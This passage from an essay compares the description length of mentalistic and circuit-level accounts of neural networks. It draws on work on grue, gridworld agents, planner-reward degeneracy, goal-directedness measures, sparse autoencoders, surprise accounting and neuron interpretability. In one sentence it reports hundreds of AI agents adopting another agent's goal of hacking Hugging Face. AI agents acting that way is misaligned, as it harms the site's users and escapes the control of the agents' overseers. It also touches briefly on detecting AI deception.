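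Aaronson calls grue a "small-n effect", which is a good reason not to worry about it in a general theory of learning. But when someone compares two accounts of one network, the size of the problem is fixed, and a definition that adds 600 bits once can exceed the difference in length between the accounts. Aaronson also says his argument does not explain why "green" fits the world better than "grue" does. He thinks this question is more about the world than about language, so no purely linguistic analysis will answer it.

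### What people can measure directly

Scorzato tries to distinguish green from grue by how each can be measured. A single direct measurement gives a central value and an error range without gaps, so a thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 degrees but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose someone measures the color of an emerald very close to the date in the definition of grue, with a slight uncertainty about the time. The result is a single range around green, but in terms of grue and bleen it splits into two separate pieces, grue if the time was before the date and bleen if it was after. The person has therefore measured color and time, and calculated grue from them.

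Scorzato argues that if someone claims to have a device that detects grue directly, either the device's error range must be wider, which makes the theory less accurate, or the theory must posit a new measurable quantity, which makes it longer. In practice, nobody using Goodman's version can tell long after the date whether a green stone is grue unless someone recorded when people first saw it.

On this basis, Scorzato defines the epistemic complexity of a theory as the shortest length of its assumptions over all equivalent formulations, in any language. Equivalent formulations must agree logically and allow the same measurements with the same precision. Ξ = 0 usually fails the second condition, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with an error range of the right kind. The minimum is therefore not trivial, and it does not depend on language. Scorzato regards this as a decisive advantage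 over Kolmogorov complexity, whose dependence on language he calls "fatal" for judging theories.

The proposal handles the honest model fairly well. Sorting old transcripts into honeptive and decest ones requires their dates, which many transcripts lack, while judging whether the answers were honest does not. The argument about error ranges is weaker for networks. A computer can record the time of every answer to the microsecond and copy every activation without error, so almost no measurement would have an error range that includes T. Researchers can also program a computer to report any combination of activations as exactly as a single one. Scorzato lets whoever states a theory specify which of its measurements are direct, and for networks they have many to choose from.

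Taking the minimum over all formulations also makes the quantity hard to find, since someone may always discover a shorter one. Scorzato accepts that scientists can only estimate it, and says that in practice they judge a theory by its existing formulation in common scientific language. Familiar vocabulary therefore still influences the estimate. He does not claim that theories with low epistemic complexity are more likely to be true. He offers the measure as a description of how scientists choose, to be tested against cases on which they agree. There is not yet much agreement about accounts of AI models.

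Scorzato's rule prefers one theory to another only if the first is better in simplicity or accuracy and no worse in the other. Applied to the 10,000 choices, with written lengths as estimates of complexity, the rule keeps both accounts. The mentalistic account is simpler, at 200 bits or at 800 with a definition of "wants", and the circuit-level account, at 1,500 bits, is more accurate. Scorzato also describes scientists as adding corrections to the less accurate theory until the two are equally accurate and then comparing complexity. For these accounts the corrections are lists of wrong predictions, so this means comparing the two-part totals, and the result again depends on how many bits are counted for "wants".

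## The length of explanations in terms of beliefs and goals

Orseau and colleagues' definition of wanting was an early attempt to measure explanations in terms of goals. They tested it on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons, and described each of its paths in two ways. In a "device" description, the triangle reacts to whatever is in front of it. In an "agent" description, it wants to reach one of the balloons and nearly always takes one of the best available steps toward it.

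The code for the device description fills in its table of moves as it goes along the path. If a context (the kind of cell ahead and the last move) has come up n times before and the triangle responded with a particular move k of those times, that move gets a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4). Encoding the first move in a new context therefore takes ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, the same as naming one of the four moves. Encoding the same move in that context takes 0.92 nats the second time and 0.69 the third.

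The agent description uses 1.39 nats to name a balloon. If every move is the single best one, a path of T moves adds ln(T + 1) nats, or about 3 nats for 20 moves. Choosing between two equally good moves adds 0.69 nats, and mistakes add more.

| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
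| Roundabout route to a balloon, 66 moves | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Random moves, 100 moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

These results mostly agree with what people would say about the paths. The roundabout route takes 66 moves when 36 would be enough, but the agent description is still shorter because that balloon is hard to reach by accident.

Both descriptions can be compared with a plain list of the moves, which explains nothing and takes 1.39 nats per move. For the circles, the list takes 34.66 nats, which is less than the agent description. For the random moves, it takes 138.63 nats, which is less than either description. The method still gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, because it assumes that every system is either a device or an agent.

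### Four goals and a free planner

The agent language contains only four goals. If it contained N equally weighted goals, naming one would take ln N nats instead of ln 4. For the straight path, the agent description is the shortest by 6.85 nats, so it would lose this advantage once N reached 4 × e^6.85, or about 3,800. This assumes that the added goals fit the path poorly. Any that fit it well would help to predict it, and N would then have to be larger to cancel the advantage.

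A list of 3,800 goals is a reasonable length. A grid with 62 open cells has 3,782 goals of the form "visit this cell, then that one", though a few of them would fit the path well. People can think of far more goals than that for an AI model.

The length of the agent description also leaves out the map and the planner, because a program works out the best moves from every cell to every balloon before the count begins. The agent description is shorter by 6.85 nats, or about 9.9 bits, which is barely more than one character of program text, so counting any written planner would make it the longer description of this path. The planner's length is fixed, as the interpreter bound implies, so it would matter less if the same planner were used for thousands of paths.

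In another path, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. The device description takes 64.49 nats. Describing the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal takes 92.14, because half the journey looks like a mistake whichever balloon it wants. If the language lets agents switch goals, the agent description takes 30.30. The device description is therefore 28 nats shorter than the agent description without that rule and 34 nats longer with it.

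Each goal switch adds to the length of the description, so allowing switches does not repeat the trick behind "grue". A switch at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats, slightly more than naming three moves outright. An agent that switched at every step would therefore have a longer description than the plain list, and a switch shortens the description only if the new goal predicts the moves that follow. The rule was included for a reason from psychology, that people often change goals partway. This reason is good when the system is a person but weaker for other systems. A device that could switch tables partway might also have done better, but the study does not include one.

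### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

Orseau and colleagues fix the planner and search for the goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens when the planner and the goal are both unknown. They are concerned with people, who often fail to do what would achieve their goals.

In their setup, a policy π gives the action the system takes in each state. A reward function R gives every action in every state a score between −1 and 1. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the system's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation cannot help to choose between compatible pairs.

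Every policy has at least three compatible pairs that nobody would take seriously:

1. The system wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and outputs π.
2. The system wants to do exactly what it does. The reward is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. The system hates everything it does. The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

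Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Under one such pair, AlphaGo's policy network has no interest in Go. Under another, it wants only to play the move it is about to play in each position. Under a third, it hates that move and always plays the move it hates most.

A preference for short descriptions does not remove such pairs, because they are short too. Given any compatible pair (p, R), a program can apply p to R to get the policy, and then build each degenerate pair from the policy in a few lines. Another short program replaces R with −R, and p with a planner −p that treats every reward as p would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel out, so the new pair produces the same policy.

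A language is c-reasonable if none of these four conversions ever adds more than c bits to the shortest description of a pair. The proof then takes two steps:

- Let m be the length of the shortest compatible pair. Converting that pair gives each degenerate pair in at most m + c bits. No compatible pair takes fewer than m bits, so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum.
- Reversing the signs of a pair adds at most c bits. Reversing them again restores the original pair, which also adds at most c bits. The lengths of a pair and its reversal therefore differ by at most c.

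The explanation "the AI wants to win and plans well" is about as long as "the AI wants to lose and plans so badly that it finds winning moves".

Every universal language is c-reasonable for some c, but the result is interesting only if c is small. Ordinary programming languages seem to have a small c, since a greedy planner needs little more than a loop and a comparison. A language with a one-bit codeword for the sensible pair has a large c, because the degenerate pairs would still need long descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

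### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum length, but not that favoring short descriptions leads to choosing one of them. If c is 100, the sensible pair could still be 100 bits shorter than every degenerate pair, and a prior of 2^−ℓ would then favor it by 2^100 to 1. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be well above the minimum length, which they conjecture.

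Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments for the conjecture are about people. A sensible pair has to specify how strongly each bias affects a person in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to reflect judgments about what is rational, which differ between cultures and can change when someone hears the same questions in another order. The policy does not contain those judgments, so they add length. Finally, people have looked for a simple recipe for thousands of years without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments mostly qualitative, since an exact definition of a sensible pair would nearly solve the problem.

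The proved results apply to AI models as well as people, because they assume only that the policy gives an action for each state. A state can include the whole history, so the results also cover policies with memory. The conjecture is less convincing for some AI systems. Suppose a programmer writes a chess program as a minimax planner with the goal of checkmate. The shortest description of its behavior may well be that planner and that goal, in which case the sensible pair is already close to the minimum length.

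The pair of planner and reward in which the program has no goal is also close to the minimum length. Its planner can contain the entire chess program, including the search for checkmate, and ignore any reward. Both descriptions contain the same search and differ only in which part is labeled "reward". The problem is worse for a trained network, because nobody wrote a planner and a goal to check the descriptions against.

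The interpretation of the reversed pair also depends on whether its number is called a reward or a cost. Many engineers who design control systems minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward. To them, a planner that keeps the number low is sensible, and a high number for losing means that losing has a high cost. The number has to be a reward for the pair to seem to describe a system that wants to lose, and the behavior doesn't show whether it is a reward or a cost.

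Armstrong and Mindermann consider penalizing running time, but this does not help because a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to have similar lengths. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but one could get around the requirement by dividing the states into two groups and using the first pair in one group and the second pair in the other.

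"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that simplicity must be combined with "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which cannot be learned from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are making a mistake.

In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker hand. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Suppose a program makes her decision. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is not above one half. Both versions call, but reading the program shows which reward Alice is after, provided that its variables mean what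 their names suggest. This assumes that a system's preferences show in the quantities it computes and how it uses them. That seems reasonable to me as a rule for programs, but it does not follow from any preference for short descriptions.

Assuming a particular planner removes most of the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a result that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published in 2002. It covers systems that plan noisily but without bias, in an environment whose workings the observer knows. The policy then determines the reward except for a "potential", which assigns a number to each state. Rewarding the system for moving to a state with a higher number and penalizing it for moving to one with a lower number doesn't change what it does. The reward can no longer be zero or reversed. This result depends on the assumption about the planner, which a system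 with systematic biases would violate.

### When the beliefs are unknown too

The observer in these examples knows the environment and assumes that the system does too. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, drop that assumption. The intentional stance is Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the paper's version, an observer attributes to the system an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, and a success signal that the system may never see. The attribution is permissible, whatever the real environment is, if the system's behavior gives the highest possible probability of at least one success in the attributed environment.

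McGregor and colleagues show that every system has a permissible attribution, and that a policy is the only optimal one for some attribution exactly when it is deterministic. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). For any deterministic policy, one can attribute to the system the belief that a single departure from the policy would make success impossible forever. One could attribute such a belief even to a falling stone, about its own path. We therefore cannot distinguish agents from other systems by behavior alone, and McGregor and colleagues point out that approaches like the gridworld study's have to overcome this problem. The gridworld study does so by leaving such goals off its list of four.

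McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive than the physical one for some systems. The framework also can't rank permissible attributions from better to worse. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on what a system can compute or remember.

Description length can supply part of what is missing. Describing the stone's strange belief requires spelling out the whole path, so the description is no shorter than a plain list and fails Dennett's test for a real pattern. "It wants to win", combined with a planner, can be much shorter than such a list. Length helps less when two attributions are both short, as in one of their examples. A system's first step either succeeds, with probability 0.9, and puts it in environment X, or fails and puts it in environment Y. The system can't tell which environment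 it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, while action B would bring a first success in Y. A system that wants at least one success should choose B, because A can help only if the system has already succeeded.

An observer who sees the system choose B could say that it is sure it is in Y. Another could say that it considers Y unlikely but does not care about succeeding twice. Both explanations are one sentence long and predict the same choice, but they differ on what the system believes.

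This is a practical problem for anyone trying to catch an AI model lying, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with dogs. People have a good idea of what a dog wants, so they can infer from its actions whether it believes there is food on the table. With a language model, they are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. The paper suggests studying models that act more, such as coding agents, because their actions could contradict what they say.

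Even if the system does have a model of the world, we can learn only so much by observing it more. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that such a model guides an agent's behavior and derive bounds on what past behavior can reveal about the agent's actions in new environments.

### Measuring how goal-directed a model is

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the incident to argue that explanations in terms of goals are increasingly useful for such systems, although mathematicians still lack precise definitions of goals and beliefs. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal-directedness, but the result of each depends on which goals it allows.

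*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better one can predict it by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. Random guessing gives an average log loss of 0.69 nats per move. Assuming that the mouse wants the cheese but errs 20% of the time reduces the loss to 0.50 nats, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would score the full 0.69.

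The score measures a saving in description length but leaves out the length of the goal. When the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of goals and reports the best score, regardless of how many goals the class contains. If the class includes goals about the system's own actions, every deterministic system can get the maximum score, because one possible goal is to do exactly what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very informative. They avoid the problem by considering only goals about things other than the system's actions, such as where the mouse ends up, and mention that complicated goals could be penalized instead. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets the full score, much as reversing both a planner and its reward leaves the policy unchanged.

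Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that nobody can list the possible goals. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it might want it now or tomorrow. They conclude that such a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about the list is strong, but their conclusion goes further than it needs to. Once the goals and the method of prediction are stated, everyone calculates the same 0.19 nats for the mouse. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weaker evidence because the networks were linear and only sorted points into groups, which requires no planning.

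Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, consider a single goal, the one in the prompt. They asked models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. They first tested skills such as measuring on their own, and used the results to estimate how well each model could do if it fully used its abilities. The score is

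(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

A model scores 2/3 if it builds a 17 cm tower when random choices would give 15 cm and full use of its ability would give 18 cm. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on some tasks. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and kept building.

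A low score shows that the model was not doing all it could for the goal in the prompt, but not that it lacked goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. If the list of goals included "build a good tower without taking long", the same run could look close to optimal.

At the other extreme, *IR³* (2026) allows almost any goal. It looks for the reward behind the changes that training with human feedback makes to a language model. It assumes that training multiplies the probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so the reward is the logarithm of that multiplier plus a constant. Such a reward exists for practically any change in behavior, so finding one is no evidence that the model has a goal. Finding a reward with a much shorter description than a list of the changes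 would be more informative. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes beliefs in the measurement. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square, and compared its moves with the optimal ones. Again the list contains one goal, and some of the model's errors suggest another. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Adding "and it is drawn to keys" would make the explanation slightly longer but predict most of these errors.

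They also trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, the map that the model seemed to be using. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. They take this as evidence that many of the errors came from mistaken beliefs about the grid rather than from a failure to pursue a goal.

Overall, however, the reconstructed maps do not predict the moves better than the real grid does. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurry map to one position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions can also permit more moves at each step. If three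 of the four moves are permitted, specifying the actual one still takes 1.58 of the original 2 bits, so accounting for a higher percentage of moves need not shorten the description.

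## The length of explanations in terms of circuits

The length of an explanation in terms of goals depends on which goals the language contains. Circuit-level accounts vary even more, because people use that name for descriptions built from quite different parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is TRUE when exactly one of two inputs is TRUE. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, so it has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections. Suppose that 7 of these, running through three of the hidden neurons, are enough to compute XOR. The network then has at least four circuit-level accounts:

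| Account | What it is written in | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Numbers | 576 |
| The 7 connections and their weights | Connections and numbers | 242 |
| The 7 connections, with a label for each neuron | Connections and names of functions | 34 |
| "It computes XOR" | Names of functions | 4 |

These figures use 32 bits for each weight and 18 bits to mark which connections to keep. Each label takes 4 bits because there are 16 possible functions of two TRUE/FALSE inputs. The three hidden neurons and the output each need one label.

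The shorter accounts omit information. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the inputs, producing values such as 0.93 and 0.08, and only the full list of weights gives the network's exact output for these. The labels omit the cutoffs that turn a neuron's activity into TRUE or FALSE. "It computes XOR" is barely a circuit-level account, since it fits every network that computes XOR. A claim that the circuit-level account is shorter than a mentalistic one therefore means little until someone specifies which circuit-level account.

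### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers explain a language model with a list of labeled features. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents a token by a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers. Researchers found these numbers hard to label one at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction across many neurons.

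A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover such directions. Its encoder turns the 768 activations into a list of perhaps 25,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature with its own fixed direction. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its feature's direction and adds the results, and the sum should be close to the original activations. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and feature activity. People or other AI models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

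Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as a two-part code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, the active features and their strengths. If L₀ features out of a dictionary of D are active, and each strength takes B bits, a token takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

In one published GPT-2 SAE, 65 of 25,000 features are active on a typical token. Identifying those features and giving each one's strength to 7 bits takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

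Researchers often compare SAEs by how few active features they need for a given error. Larger dictionaries tend to do better on this measure because they can have a more specific feature for each situation. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every possible set of activations, so exactly one feature is active each time and the SAE is just a lookup table. Description length penalizes larger dictionaries because specifying each active feature takes more bits. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary adds 1 bit per active feature, so it shortens the description only if the number of active features falls from 65 to 62 or fewer.

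For the lookup table, Ayonrinde and colleagues assume one entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens, with 50,257 choices for each token. They report 13,993 bits per token, but their own formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. The corrected figure is still higher than the ordinary SAE's, but by much less than they reported. A stronger objection to the lookup table is that its decoder would contain 50,257^128 directions, which nobody could transmit. The ordinary SAE's decoder contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at 7 bits each, and the savings per token make up for that after about 34,000 tokens.

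Those savings depend heavily on how much error the reader will accept. The GPT-2 SAE captures 93% of the variance in the activations. If the missing 7% falls evenly across the 768 numbers, knowing the reconstruction saves only about 1.9 of the 7 bits for each number. By this rough estimate, restoring the original precision would take about 3,900 more bits, for a total of about 5,300, almost as long as sending the activations directly. The missing part does matter to the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

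Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs of different sizes that had the same error. The features in small dictionaries looked like dots or fragments, and those in very large ones looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The shortest description used a dictionary of intermediate size, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, but people write digits with pen strokes, so everyone knew beforehand what a good vocabulary would look like, and nobody knows this for a language model.

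Description length can also be used to decide when a feature should split into narrower ones. Suppose one feature is active on French text and another on recipes, each for 10% of tokens. An SAE could instead have three features, for French text that isn't a recipe, recipes that aren't in French, and French recipes. The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, because a French recipe activates one feature instead of two. But if language and subject are independent, recording which features are active takes 0.954 bits per token with three features and 0.938 with two. If French recipes make up 8% of tokens, the three-feature version takes only 0.685 bits, while the two-feature version still takes 0.938, so splitting is worthwhile.

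This comparison uses a code that describes each feature separately. A code based on how often each combination of features occurs would give both versions the same length, because either set of features determines the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues require features to be separately describable because people can't keep track of thousands of interactions. The requirement is sensible, but nothing in the network imposes it.

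Even a fixed dictionary may not give a unique explanation. Suppose three features have the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − 3f₁. Then

f₁ + f₂ = 4f₁ + f₃.

The same activations can therefore be described as "a little of feature 1 and some of feature 2" or "a lot of feature 1 and some of feature 3". Both descriptions use two active features and have the same error, but the labels of features 2 and 3 may be unrelated. The SAE's encoder outputs one of the two descriptions, and a different encoder for the same dictionary could output the other.

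Description length can break this tie if the code gives rare strengths longer codewords. If feature 1 has strength 1 in a quarter of cases and strength 4 in one case out of 64, the first description is 4 bits shorter, other things being equal. The tie remains if the code uses 7 bits for every strength.

### Surprise accounting

A list of active features describes what happens inside a network, but it doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is looking for explanations of the second kind. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) scores them by

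total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation points out, and the second measures how unlikely the behavior still is given those coincidences. Both are in bits, as in a two-part code. But a two-part code for a network's outputs could replace the network with anything shorter that gives the same outputs, whereas surprise accounting has to explain why this particular network gives them.

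ARC's example is a circuit with eight TRUE/FALSE inputs. They pass through a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A second tree receives the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two trees. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC shortens the explanation in steps:

1. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.
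2. The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Noticing this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The outputs then take 256 × log₂(4/3) = 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. On the first layer of wires, each wire has a NOT exactly when its counterpart in the other tree does not. On all later wires, the two trees match. There are 15 pairs of wires, so the pattern takes 15 more bits. It makes the trees disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. The total falls very slightly, to 107.17 bits.
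4. Every AND in one tree corresponds to an OR in the other. This takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. Since "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the second tree always outputs the opposite of the first. One of them is always TRUE, so the final OR is too. The behavior is no longer surprising at all, and the total is 23 bits.

ARC has good reason to believe that no shorter explanation exists, because it built the circuit. It chose the first tree at random, made a negated copy and joined the two with an OR. This took 23 binary choices, which matches the total.

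The count assumes that every gate was equally likely to be AND or OR. Replying to a reader's comment, Jacob Hilton of ARC agreed that the 1 bit for the OR gate came from a "somewhat arbitrary" choice of reference class, the set of circuits from which this one is assumed to be drawn. He added that the problem of choosing one remained unresolved.

Suppose the gates could also have been XOR or XNOR (TRUE when both inputs are the same), with all four kinds equally likely. Identifying a gate then takes 2 bits instead of 1, and the totals change:

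| Explanation | AND or OR | AND, OR, XOR or XNOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 107.25 | 108.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOTs | 107.17 | 123.01 |
| The same, plus the pattern of gates | 23 | 31 |

Adding the pattern of NOTs shortens the explanation by 0.08 bits in the first reference class but lengthens it by almost 15 bits in the second. The pattern helps only if later gates preserve the disagreement between the two trees. Each layer halves the correlation when there are two kinds of gate, but cuts it to an eighth when there are four, so the probability of TRUE then rises only to 75.05%.

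The full explanation has the lowest total in both columns, by at least 77 bits. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, its total would be 47 bits, still far lower than the others. It would lose first place only under a reference class in which the circuit's actual gates were extremely rare. A modest change in the reference class was enough to reverse the order of the two partial explanations, and the explanations people have of real networks are mostly partial.

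A trained network also has no obvious reference class, because training doesn't pick weights the way someone picks random gates. ARC expects to build its explanations while a network trains, so that they can account for how training shaped it. If the network has memorized some facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation unless another explanation has a lower total.

### How many circuits fit one network

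The XOR network is small enough that Méloux and colleagues could check every possible circuit in it. They ran each circuit with all the other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in these circuits with logic gates. A neuron could be labeled with a gate if its activity separated the cases in which that gate is TRUE from those in which it is FALSE. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent sets of labels in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

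They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that could carry out its steps. They tried two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is TRUE and that the inputs are not both TRUE. The other checks whether only the first or only the second is TRUE. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

The median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training the same network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

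The counts make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is. The whole network also counts as a circuit under the definition that Méloux and colleagues use, and many other circuits probably differ only by a connection that has no effect. A preference for short descriptions would remove most of those, but it would not settle which algorithm the network uses, because which algorithm is shorter depends on the gates available. With AND, OR and NAND (TRUE unless both inputs are TRUE), the first algorithm takes three gates and the second takes five. With only OR and "the first but not the second", the first algorithm takes four gates and the second takes three.

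Méloux and colleagues doubt that Occam's razor can solve the problem of multiple explanations, and question whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They leave open whether this matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

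### Neurons or learned features

The choice of parts became a public dispute in late 2026. In October, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It argues that researchers have misread the evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (counting positive and negative activity separately) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

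These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this, using the example of whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job, and thinks the choice matters little. It matters more for description length, because each additional job makes the label longer. One neuron he describes first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron's history connects the three, but a label that predicts when it will fire must still include all of them.

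A better vocabulary can also replace two descriptions with one. A neuron in an early image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that it responds to a V shape common to both. If so, the label "cat face or front of a car" can be shortened to "V shape", which also predicts that the neuron will respond to V shapes on other things.

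Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, so a label describing its output needs only that word, while a label describing its inputs needs two unrelated topics. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

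This weakens the main argument for learned features, which was that neurons were too tangled to describe. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weakens it further, because it found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as SAE features do. All this work concerns neurons in MLP layers, the parts of a language model that process each token separately. If the two kinds of description are equally sparse, neurons have an advantage, because their directions are already part of the network and nobody has to train or transmit a dictionary. This advantage applies only to readers who have the network, since anyone else would need the neurons' directions sent to them as a dictionary too.

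*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study from Goodfire, measured how much of this neural activity a description can ignore. The researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. That leaves 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer. By the formula for SAEs, again with 7 bits per strength, describing these 320 takes 6,080 bits per token and layer, compared with 28,672 for all 4,096. The researchers also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, when the alternative was random text. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

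However, larger models may not be easier to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed when its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. The largest model looks simpler by share, but listing its active neurons takes at least twenty times as many bits as for the smallest.

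Other critics doubt that short labels provide much understanding. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be largely right, because labeling most neurons does not explain how they work together, and a description of their connections could be far longer than the labels.

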